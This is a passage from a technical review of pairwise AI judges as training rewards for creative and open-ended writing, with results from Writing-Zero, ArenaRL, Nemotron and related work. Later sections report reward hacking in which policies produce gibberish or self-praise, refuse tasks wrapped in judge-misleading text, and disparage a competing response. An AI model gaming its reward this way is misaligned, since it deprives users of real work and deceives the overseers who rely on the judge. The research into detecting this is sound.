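The advantages within a single group can still be badly unbalanced. If the reference is the 13th-best response, 12 responses win, and the 12th-best gets the same +1 as the best. GRPO's normalisation would give the winners +0.58 and the other four −1.73, values that reflect how easy it was to win. Subtracting the group's mean would require no extra judge calls and would remove some of the luck in the choice of reference.

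In *UniCreative*, Wei and colleagues keep GRPO's normalisation but draw a separate opponent for each response from the other five in its group. A win is worth 2 points and a loss −2. A response loses 5 points if it uses an outline when the task does not call for one or omits a required outline. A winner with the wrong structure therefore gets −3 and ranks below a loser with the right one. Because opponents are drawn separately, a response's reward again depends partly on which one it gets.

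### Results of Writing-Zero

Jia and colleagues used both methods to train each of two starting models: Qwen3-32B-Base, which had no prior training on instructions, and an in-house model that had already learned from examples. The comparison runs used a scalar reward model and GRPO. WritingBench scores are out of 10. The in-house test has 211 requests, and its scores come from a separate scalar model trained on human preferences between earlier responses to those requests.

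| Starting model | Further training | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | none | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | scalar rewards, GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| In-house model | none | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| In-house model | scalar rewards, GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| In-house model | pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

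The model with the highest WritingBench score, 8.87, was producing largely gibberish. Jia and colleagues saw this happen early in training and crossed out the score in their results. On the in-house test, the same model scored 2.83, well below Writing-Zero's 3.84.

This also weakens the evidence from *UniCreative*. Wei and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100 on WritingBench, and that smaller models gained 6 and 10.6 points. But their main results include no policy trained on scalar rewards, and a failed model scored highest on WritingBench in another laboratory's tests.

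The scalar-trained version of Qwen3-32B-Base also wrote longer responses than Writing-Zero, averaging 1,872 units of length against 1,292. Redundant explanations, in which the model tells the user how well its text meets the request, took up 417 of those units for the scalar-trained model and 58 for Writing-Zero. This accounts for about 60% of the difference in length. But the scalar-trained model is the one that collapsed, so it is a weak baseline.

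Examples from the in-house models are more ordinary. Asked for a farewell card to a cat after 15 years together, the scalar-trained model writes four versions and explains its design in four points, while Writing-R1 writes one card and explains it in five. Asked for a message to a heartbroken friend, Writing-R1 writes only the message, while the scalar-trained model adds an analysis of its own metaphors.

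Jia and colleagues also had people compare responses to 166 requests. Writing-R1 beat the model it started from 47 times and lost 13 times, with 106 ties, which is very unlikely to be chance. Against the scalar-trained model, it won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time (sign test, excluding ties), so these ratings do not establish that the pairwise method was better than the scalar one. If the true rates match the observed ones, a reliable test would need roughly 600 requests.

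### A less accurate judge and a better policy

The pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar model. On cultural and creative writing, it agreed with the human preference on 57.5% of pairs, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model. On everyday texts such as messages and social media posts, it agreed on 54.8%, compared with 62.8%. However, the policies trained with the pairwise judge scored higher on the in-house test.

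Differences in training explain the difference in accuracy. The scalar model learned from about 200,000 pairs and the pairwise judge from about 10,000. Jia and colleagues had also selected those 10,000 with a scalar model, preferring pairs with a large gap in score, so the judge trained on few close comparisons. They then stopped its training early, by which point the software was discarding more than 95% of prompts because the judge was always right or always wrong on them.

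Low judge accuracy slows training but doesn't necessarily push it in the wrong direction. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, a judge that is right 57.5% of the time gives the better response an average reward of 0.15, and one that is right 64.7% of the time gives it 0.29. The weaker judge therefore needs about four times as many comparisons to provide the same evidence. A training run makes many comparisons, so random errors will mostly cancel out.

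Systematic errors do not cancel out, and accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not measure how many there are. A scalar model that overrates self-praise may still do well on human-preference pairs if few of the texts contain any. Once the policy learns to praise itself, the mistake affects almost every group. The pairwise judge may be harder to mislead because it writes out its reasons and is instructed to lower the relevance score of responses with unnecessary information. This fits the shorter explanations and the absence of gibberish, and would also fit the finding in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that the more accurate format often led to the worse policy.

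The random reference is a less convincing explanation, because GRPO also compared the scalar-trained policy's responses with one another, through the group mean. The size of the updates could matter more. In a group of 16, a response with an extremely high scalar score can get an advantage of up to 3.87 under GRPO, while BRPO never gives more than 1. A policy that produced gibberish with an extreme score would therefore have moved towards it faster under GRPO.

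Jia and colleagues changed the judge and the algorithm together, so their results cannot separate these explanations. It would help to run BRPO with the scalar model, giving +1 to each response that scores higher than the reference, and GRPO with the pairwise judge's verdicts. The puzzle may also be smaller than the headline figures suggest. The pairwise method's lead on the in-house test was only 0.24 points when training started from the in-house model, compared with 1.01 from Qwen3-32B-Base, where the scalar run had failed.

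More votes made the pairwise judge slightly more accurate, reaching 59.2% on creative writing with eight votes. Using two votes during training raised Writing-Zero's in-house score from 3.84 to 3.86. That gain is too small to justify running the judge twice, though a response also had to win both votes, so every disagreement between them gave a reward of −1.

### Use in released models

Laboratories have also used pairwise judges to train publicly released models. The best-documented examples compare the policy's responses with one another rather than with a fixed reference.

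The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025. According to the announcement on Kimi, the company's website, the model acts as its own critic on tasks without checkable answers, following written rubrics. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model, lists creative writing among these tasks and describes the critic as comparing responses in pairs. According to *Kimi K2*, a summary of the technical report, the developers first trained the critic on preference data, and it then ranked all the responses by comparing them in pairs.

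A judge's tendency to favour its own outputs does no obvious harm here, because all the candidates are its own. A greater risk is that the critic shares the policy's blind spots. The rubrics guard against at least one known fault. According to a tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean, the rubrics prohibit opening praise and justifications, which resemble the explanations that Jia and colleagues measured.

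*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives more detail about NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter model. The judge, a much larger Qwen3 model with further training, reads two responses and reasons about them. It then scores each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). In training, the judge lost a point for every point by which any of these three numbers differed from the human label. NVIDIA showed it each pair in both orders.

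For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 calls, so the developers arranged the responses in a ring and compared each one with the next, which took only 16 calls. Each response appears once in the first slot and once in the second, and its reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. If the first slot adds a fixed amount b to a score, every response's reward rises by b/2, and subtracting the group's mean removes this bias without judging any pair twice.

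Averaging scores also makes a response's reward depend less on which neighbour it is compared with, because the neighbour only provides context for the score. A response that loses both comparisons by 4 to 5 gets a reward of 4, while one that wins both by 3 to 2 gets 3.

The exception is a tie in the helpfulness scores. The software breaks the tie with the ranking s, adding 3.5 − s to the first response's score and subtracting the same amount from the second's. If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 3, their scores become 4.5 and 3.5. If the ranking is 2, they become 5.5 and 2.5, a three-point gap between responses that the judge rated equally helpful. Such contradictory verdicts may be rare, but this rule gives them a lot of influence.

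Training with this reward made the responses longer. Most of the growth was in the model's private reasoning, which the judge never saw, so NVIDIA does not regard it as reward hacking. NVIDIA added up to half a point for short reasoning and up to half a point for short answers, relative to the rest of the group. The shortest responses earned further bonuses if their quality was in the top fifth. Verbosity then fell by 30% during training, with no loss of accuracy according to the report.

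On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, judged by GPT-4.1, the finished model scored 63.2, a Qwen3 model of similar size scored 66.0, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored 25.9. The three models differ in almost every part of their training, so these scores do not measure the value of pairwise rewards. NVIDIA does not report results for a version trained without pairwise rewards.

Eighteen months earlier, NVIDIA had preferred a scalar model that predicts scores for several qualities of a single response, described in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). It had found this better than a scalar model trained on rankings at distinguishing helpful responses from ones that were merely long. NVIDIA later increased its use of comparison in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which follows the same training recipe as *Nemotron 3 Nano* but replaces the ring with comparisons between all pairs of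 responses to each prompt. The developers chose this to improve the quality of the training signal.

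## Rewards from ranking a whole group

Comparing every pair in a group of N responses, as NVIDIA did for *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, gives each response between 0 and N − 1 wins but takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. Several methods therefore try to get nearly the same ranking from fewer comparisons.

### Tournaments and their cost

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba proposed ArenaRL, which trains agents on rankings to avoid discriminative collapse. They tried five ways of scheduling the comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons each one needs for eight responses.

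| Schedule | How it works | Comparisons | Calls, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | every response meets every other | 28 | 56 |
| Single anchor | seven responses each meet the eighth | 7 | 14 |
| Swiss rounds | three rounds, each pairing responses with equal records | 12 | 24 |
| Double elimination | a response drops out after two losses | 14 | 28 |
| Seeded single elimination | comparisons with an anchor set the draw for a knockout | 14 | 28 |

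The savings grow with the group. For 16 responses, seeded elimination takes 30 comparisons and all pairs take 120.

The main weakness of a knockout is that the results depend on the draw. With a random draw and a perfect judge, the second-best of eight responses has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, in which case it goes out in the same round as the worst. Seeding is meant to prevent this. The policy writes one response, the anchor, by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The judge compares the other seven with the anchor, and their scores give a provisional order. In the first round, the top seed meets the bottom seed, the next highest meets the next lowest, and so on. The top two seeds can meet only in the final.

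### Preferences that go in circles

All these schedules produce a ranking, but the judge's preferences may not contain one. Suppose a judge compares three replies in the voice of Li Bai on style, usefulness and brevity, and prefers whichever reply is better on two of the three. The criteria rank the replies as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | a | b | c |
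| Usefulness | b | c | a |
| Brevity | c | a | b |

Overall preferences can form a cycle even when each criterion ranks the replies consistently. For example, if the reply that wins on two of three criteria is preferred, a can beat b on style and brevity, b can beat c on style and usefulness, and c can beat a on usefulness and brevity. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in majority voting in 1785. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that many apparent inconsistencies in language models arise this way, from a mixture of several consistent orderings.

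As in Swamy and colleagues' example, no scores can reproduce a cycle. Bradley-Terry probabilities make the failure measurable. The log-odds for each pair equal a difference between two scores, so around the loop they must cancel:

(r_a − r_b) + (r_b − r_c) + (r_c − r_a) = 0

If the judge prefers a to b, b to c and c to a with 70% probability each, the three log-odds are all 0.85 and add up to 2.54. The best-fitting scores are equal, so they predict 50% for every pair.

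A developer can still compute rewards from the verdicts. The Copeland count is the number of opponents that a response beats more often than not. The Borda count, in this setting, amounts to its average win rate. Suppose a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 60% of the time, and c beats a 60% of the time:

| Response | Copeland count | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 65% |
| b | 1 | 35% |
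| c | 1 | 50% |

With Copeland counts, all three get the same reward, so this group would give GRPO no training signal. Average win rates rank a first because it beats b so often, although it usually loses to c. Neither result is wrong, because the three have no true order.

Both counts also depend on the rest of the group. If the policy writes a second reply very similar to b, a gains another easy win and leads by either count. Training would then encourage replies like a, which would make replies like c more successful. In principle, the policy could keep moving around the cycle without settling.

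A knockout hides cycles altogether. Suppose there is a weak fourth reply, d, and the judge always picks the usual winner of each pair. If a meets b in the first round, c becomes champion. If a meets c, the champion is b, and if a meets d, it is a. The draw decides the ranking, which looks equally definite each time.

### How often AI judges produce cycles

Three comparisons without ties have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that picks each winner at random produces cycles in 25% of triples.

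*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two older judges gave non-transitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The judges compared three chatbots' answers to the same instruction and saw every pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots differed widely in ability, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% whichever chatbots were compared, which is close to chance. Position bias explained only some of the inconsistency. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, the cycles disappeared.

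*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgments of long answers, 12.2% of Llama-4's and 15.3% of Gemini-2.5's. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that weaker judges generally produce more cycles, but in *LFQA-HP-1M* Gemini-2.5's rate was three times that of GPT-4o, an older model.

Cycles can be much rarer. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on political science data and compared every pair among 80 responses. Only 639 of the 82,160 triples, or 0.8%, were cycles. Scores still would not have fitted the preferences exactly. If a usually beats b and b usually beats c, a Bradley-Terry model requires a to beat c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. That held in only 80% of cases.

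Noise can cause a cycle even when the judge's underlying preferences are not circular. Suppose three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Single verdicts on the three pairs will form a cycle 12.7% of the time, about as often as Llama-4's did. The rate also depends on how a cycle is defined. *TrustJudge* counts a case as circular even when a beats b, b beats c, and a ties with c, so treating conflicting verdicts from the two orders as ties could raise the rate.

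*Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles mostly as errors and filters out the verdicts that cause them before training. Some cycles may be real, according to the paper, for instance when one response is more accurate and another more creative. Filtering may therefore remove some sound verdicts in fiction and role-play, where qualities often compete.

A group of eight responses contains 56 triples. If cycles occurred at GPT-4-Turbo's rate for similar chatbots, an average group would contain almost five. This is a good reason to prefer comparing all pairs or running repeated tournaments to a single knockout when the judge is inconsistent.

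### How ArenaRL computes its rewards

In ArenaRL, the judge reads two complete attempts at a task, including the reasoning, the calls to tools such as a map search, and the final answer. It scores both attempts, then scores them again in the opposite order, and the software adds each attempt's two scores. Suppose attempt i gets 8 and attempt j gets 7 in one order, while i gets 6 and j gets 8 in the other. The totals are 14 for i and 15 for j, so j wins.

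PPR-GDE would have treated this pair as a tie, but ArenaRL uses the size of the leads to decide it. A fixed bonus for the first slot cancels out, as it does in NVIDIA's ring. Exact ties can still occur, and the published pseudocode then advances the attempt listed second, which in the first round is the lower seed.

After the tournament, the software ranks the attempts by how far they advanced, and by their accumulated scores if they dropped out in the same round. The champion has rank 0 and the last attempt has rank N − 1. The reward is

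r_i = 1 − rank_i / (N − 1)

and GRPO's normalisation turns it into an advantage. With eight attempts, the advantages are always +1.53, +1.09, +0.65, +0.22 and the same four values with a minus sign.

Fixed advantages prevent bunching, but they can exaggerate small differences, as win counts can. The method has no equivalent of PPR-GDE's ties, so it cannot reduce an update when the judge is unsure.

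To compare the schedules, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to plan trips, with eight attempts per group. They measured how often two AI judges preferred its work to that of a strong commercial model, excluding ties. Reinforcement learning raised this win rate from 16.4% to 27.8% with a single anchor, 28.3% with Swiss rounds, 30.2% with double elimination, 32.5% with seeded single elimination and 32.9% with all pairs.

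Seeded elimination did about as well as all pairs on average with half the comparisons, but the two differed more on individual tasks. All pairs led by 6.4 points on planning routes with several stops and trailed by 3.6 on finding nearby places. The test had 250 requests, so a win rate near 32% has a standard error of roughly three points, and the order of the best three schedules is uncertain. Double elimination started from a random draw, so its lower score may reflect the lack of seeding more than the format.

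### Results against pointwise scoring

The main experiments used groups of 16 responses for travel and writing, up from eight, and groups of eight for research reports. The GRPO baseline used the same judge and criteria, but the judge scored each response alone.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, win rate | 16.4% | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Research reports, valid answers | 32% | 17% | 99% |
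| Research reports, win rate among valid answers | 16.7% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Writing, average score out of 100 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |
| Writing, literature and arts only | 63.7 | 66.8 | 75.0 |

These are large gains, but the comparison isn't fair to GRPO. ArenaRL's judge received the whole working process, while the baseline's judge received only the final answer. The agent tests evaluated both, so only ArenaRL had been trained on everything they measured. The research results suggest that this mattered, because the models often ran out of room before finishing a report, and a judge that reads only final answers has little information for correcting how an agent works.

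*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, helps separate the two effects because it includes two pairwise baselines whose judges saw only final answers. On travel planning, a method that compares all pairs reached 32.2%, and Writing-Zero's comparison with a random reference reached 25.8%. About 60% of ArenaRL's lead over GRPO can therefore be achieved without showing the judge the process. The all-pairs method needed 960 comparisons per training step and ArenaRL needed 240, while GRPO needed 128 scores.

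The writing result is more relevant to open-ended generation and probably less affected by the confound, since writing involves no tool calls. One of ArenaRL's biggest leads over GRPO was 8.2 points on literature and arts, but the two were level on answering open questions. All the scores came from AI judges, though.

Qwen3-Max, one of the two judges used to evaluate the agent tasks, had also supplied the training rewards. The researchers checked the evaluations against human ratings, found 73.9% agreement, and concluded that ArenaRL had not simply been trained to fit its judge's preferences. The agreement makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because the 26% of verdicts that differed from the human ratings could mostly favour ArenaRL. Asking people to choose directly between ArenaRL's plans and GRPO's would be a better test.

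### A test with the same judge and data

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write research reports, changing only how they turned the judge's feedback into a reward. In their method, they pair responses at random in a knockout tournament, give each response one point per win, and repeat the tournament with new random pairings. Repetition reduces the effect of lucky pairings, as seeding does in ArenaRL. The table shows scores out of 100 for groups of eight responses, after one and two passes through the training data.

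| Reward | Comparisons per group | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score, GRPO | none | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores on separate criteria, GRPO | none | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores on separate criteria, GDPO | none | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
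| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Eight knockouts | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

Comparing all pairs clearly beat ordinary GRPO with either kind of score. But GDPO, a variant of GRPO designed for several rewards, matched all-pairs comparison after two passes without comparing anything. So how a developer combines scores can matter as much as whether they use scores or comparisons.

The knockout results are too uneven to identify a best number of repeats. More repeats should make the ranking more reliable, yet three knockouts gave the best result after one pass and the worst after two. Differences of five points or more may therefore be chance variation between training runs. The headline gain of 4.52 points may also be due to chance, because it comes from the best of ten tournament settings, including some in which the judge picked two winners from four responses. That gain is over the all-pairs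 method, and the gain over GDPO is 4.38 points. The same model was used as the training judge and the evaluator.

### A policy that judges itself

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate judge. The policy writes four responses to a prompt, then compares each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. A response's basic reward is its number of wins divided by all 24 verdicts. The paper calls this a Copeland method, but it is closer to a Borda count, because a response that loses a pair by three verdicts to one still gets credit for the one it won.

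Two adjustments limit length. The software ignores pairs whose lengths differ by more than about 20%, and it multiplies each remaining win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. These rules kept the average summary at around 600 tokens. Without them, summaries grew past 1,000 tokens within a few rounds of training.

SERL also trains the model as a judge. A verdict earns +1 if its winner ranks above its loser in the group's overall ranking, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if they tie. This rewards agreement with the model's other verdicts, which may be wrong.

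Training with SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 52.4% to 59.9%, close to the 62.2% of the much larger Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o also compared 300 pairs of story continuations, each in both orders. The trained model beat its starting version 78 times and lost 9 times, with 213 ties. It won 31 times and lost 28 against a model trained with Online-DPO, a simpler method in which the model also compares its own responses. The self-generated comparisons evidently helped with stories, but SERL's reward had no visible advantage over Online-DPO.

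SERL includes a training run without swapping, which the PPR-GDE experiments lack. In that run, the judge came to favour the second slot. The AlpacaEval result fell to 54.0%, and in summarisation the unswapped version won 38 comparisons against the full method and lost 83. For stories it won 22 and lost 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The reward for consistent judging probably made the bias worse. If the model always picks the second response and always sees lower-numbered responses first, the ranking follows the numbering, and every verdict gets a reward of +1 for agreeing with the ranking. If half the comparisons are swapped, always picking the second response gives all four responses equal wins, and every verdict gets 0. Swapping may therefore matter more in SERL than with a fixed judge, because training cannot reinforce a fixed judge's bias.

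### Credit for individual steps

Ranking gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, even if only a few steps decided the outcome. ArenaFlow keeps ArenaRL's tournament but also has the judge identify the steps that won each comparison. If an attempt has a positive advantage A, a step's advantage becomes A(1 + g), where g runs from 0 to 1 and is highest for steps the judge credits with wins in later rounds, where opponents are stronger. The judge also writes successful strategies as reusable instructions, and the software adds the three most suitable to later prompts.

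On travel planning, ArenaFlow reached 55.4% and ArenaRL 35.9% when neither had prior training on example trips. Removing ArenaFlow's extra credit for steps lowered its result to 48.6%, and removing its stored instructions lowered it to 41.2%, so the instructions contributed more to the gain. On a sample of 200 comparisons, the judge's choice of decisive steps matched human annotations fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and omissions) of 79.5 out of 100. An agent's tool calls are natural steps to credit, but it is less obvious how a judge would divide a poem or a short reply in character.

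## What the reported gains in quality measure

Most of the reported gains from pairwise rewards are scores that one AI judge gave to text from a policy trained with another. A higher score can mean that the text better matches the preferences of the judge used in training, of other AI judges, of human readers in general, or of the person who sent the message. Text can improve by one of these measures without improving by the others. The user who asked Li Bai what makes people feel warm may have wanted one line, even if both judges and most readers prefer the long verse.

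Cao and colleagues do not name the model that supplied their rewards or the one that scored style, knowledge and general answer quality, so the same model may have done both. Either way, the criteria overlap because the reward prompt and the style measure, CUS, both include the character's way of speaking. Every trained model gained at least 0.67 points on CUS, but scores on RAW, which ignores style, fell for the two larger models.

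Using different models for training and evaluation does not always make the two independent. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to turn preference pairs into checklists for the policy's reasoning. A Qwen model scored the reasoning against these checklists during training, and GPT-4.1 compared the finished models' answers. The five models trained with the checklist reward led the same models trained without it by 8 to 11 percentage points (wins minus losses). GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so some of that lead may reflect their shared preferences.

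### How optimisation finds the remaining errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score for a response y as

J(y) = r_true(y) + B(y) + ε

where r_true is the real quality, B is the judge's bias towards features such as length or flattery, and ε is noise. In these terms, reward hacking is training that raises the average of B instead of r_true. Judging in both orders removes the slot preference and some of the noise, but B belongs to the response and moves with it.

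A small bias can have a large effect because training acts on it thousands of times. Suppose 10% of a policy's responses end with a line praising the answer, and these responses win 60% of comparisons with equally good responses that lack the line. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1. If p is the share of responses with the line, their average reward is 0.2(1 − p), and the average for the others is −0.2p. The difference is always 0.2, so the pressure to add the line does not weaken as the line becomes more common. In a simple model of training, the line takes as long to go from 10% to 50% of responses as from 50% to 90%. When responses from one group are compared with each other, the reward curve does not show this change, because wins and losses cancel and the average reward stays at zero.

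The standard account of over-optimisation comes from experiments that Gao and colleagues released in 2022. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates their result for a policy that maximises a learned reward while staying within a KL divergence K of its starting point. True quality first grows roughly in proportion to √K, then declines once K passes a value K*. K* must depend on how many human comparisons were used to train the reward.

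The square root follows if the starting model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, because the best policy within a distance K then raises the average reward by σ√(2K). Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the distance. If the judge's errors are also normal and unrelated to quality, a fixed share of this gain is a gain in true quality. For example, if quality and error have equal variances, true quality rises by half as much as the reward. True quality would never fall under these assumptions, so a decline requires errors that displace quality at the highest rewards, such as when a response praises itself instead of answering.

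### Whether comparisons delay the decline or prevent it

The best evidence that comparisons help comes from image generation. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found that training directly on a model's scores made the images drift towards a dark style. Converting the same model's scores into win rates within each group substantially reduced the drift, so the improvement did not require a judge that looks at two images together. But the conversion preserves the order of the scores, and if the model still scores a darker image higher, that image still wins. Using win rates limits the influence of extreme scores without correcting any bias towards dark images, so it is more likely to slow the drift than to stop it.

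Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect on speed in a test on mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a Gemini model with a weaker Gemini model as its judge. The judge did not see the correct answers, but the researchers used them to track the trained model's accuracy. When the judge assessed one solution at a time, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell.

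Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it picked, hoping that a correct solution would make an incorrect one less convincing. With the same total number of judgments, the policy exploited this judge faster than it exploited one that saw a single solution at a time. They conclude that comparisons trained the policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, which depended on more than correctness. The experiment was preliminary and had no separate validation data, and they did not study its outputs in detail. Still, the explanation should apply to fiction too, since a more sensitive judge also detects irrelevant differences more reliably.

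Training on more prompts offers only limited protection. When Kenton and colleagues used a fifth of their training data, the policy's ability to solve new problems fell more than its ability to convince the judge of its answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested general requests, using the model gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in for true quality. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, used these judges to train policies, and had gpt-oss-120b evaluate the policies. When the judges scored responses without reasoning first, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell sharply. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and declined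 later, but neither a 14-billion-parameter judge nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

Pairwise comparison did not prevent reward hacking either. The researchers trained another judge to choose between two responses, and it agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90% of test pairs. They rewarded each response with its win rate against the rest of its group, but the policy still showed severe reward hacking. The experiment does not show whether comparison delayed the decline, because the pairwise and pointwise runs used different numbers of judge calls.

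The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, also deteriorates as the policy moves further from its starting point. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

### When a second judge is fooled too

Judges that reasoned before answering seemed to solve the problem in the experiments with gpt-oss-120b. The scores that gpt-oss-120b gave the policies rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. One of these policies had started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the researchers read its outputs, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks and was surrounding its refusals with text that misled the judge.

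This also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which scored the policy at 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A version trained with a pairwise reasoning judge reached 90.8%. Some of its text made the competing response look as if it had ignored the user's instructions. This trick depends on the judge seeing both responses, and swapping their order does not protect against it.

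A further test in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* suggests that a policy's ratings depend on the relationship between the judge used to train it and the judge used to evaluate it. Some reasoning judges had learned from both gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and its scores, and others only from its scores. Among the 4-billion-parameter judges, the two kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally, at 85.9 and 85.1 out of 100. Yet gpt-oss-120b gave high ratings only to policies trained with judges that had learned from its reasoning. High ratings may therefore show how closely the training judge resembled the evaluator. GPT-4.1 is not a fully independent check, since OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b.

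*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second judge to detect hacking during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses, and a widening gap between their scores is the warning sign. A judge that scores every response one point too high does not widen the gap, but a bias towards ornate prose can, because it adds more to the average score as such prose becomes more common. The method can detect only errors that the judges do not share. If both judges favour ornate prose, both sets of scores rise together and the gap stays small.

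Adding more judges makes shared errors less likely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a criterion as met only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree that it is. Their verdicts matched human graders' fairly well, with F1 scores of about 79 to 81 out of 100, but the tasks were in medicine and science. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also changes the criteria by using two outside judges that don't see the training rubric. These judges did see a reference answer, which helps in grading factual questions but would be a poor standard for a story that can succeed in many ways.

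### Preference for a judge's own or familiar text

Many studies have found that AI judges favour their own answers, but some of this apparent self-preference is ordinary error. A judge that answered a question badly may also struggle to recognise a better answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two effects by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They measured self-preference as the difference between how often the judge picks its own inferior answer and how often it picks the other model's.

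On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own inferior answer 39.1% of the time and other models' inferior answers about 32% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves 6.8 percentage points of self-preference. The same correction reduced Gemma 2 9B's figure from 43.5 to 22.9 points. Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference across all their experiments to the judge's uncertainty. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant after the correction. Asking judges to reason first did not reliably reduce the remaining self-preference.

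After the correction, self-preference is a smaller problem than earlier studies suggested, but it is not negligible for open-ended tasks. On AlpacaEval, it was close to zero for the three smallest Qwen2.5 models and 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. These results rely on other AI models' judgments of which answers were inferior, so they could include biases that those models share.

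Even when all the candidates come from one policy, some resemble the judge's own writing more than others. If the judge prefers those, training could move the policy towards the judge's style, and a related evaluator could then reward that style again. Roytburg and colleagues tested models as judges of their own responses, so their results do not show how strongly judges favour responses from related models.

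*QUBRIC* (2026) offers some evidence against a large advantage from using related models as training judge and evaluator. It trained policies with different judges and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to evaluate them. The policy trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge was competitive with the one trained with a Sonnet judge. But the Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses during training, so more of that policy's outputs hit the token limit, which may have hidden any benefit from using related models.

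Familiarity is hard to measure, but one common measure is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compared answers in different languages. When the question was in English, most judges favoured English answers, even though the researchers averaged both presentation orders for all but one judge. For one judge, the correlation between preference and perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the judge still favoured English when the difference in perplexity was held constant. The questions were factual, but the results show that a judge can have a stable preference that neither presentation order nor perplexity fully explains.

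### Narrowing and the majority's taste

In the role-playing experiments, every training method lowered all three diversity measures on every model. Some of this narrowing is desirable, since untrained models give some replies that are out of character, but training can also remove good alternatives.

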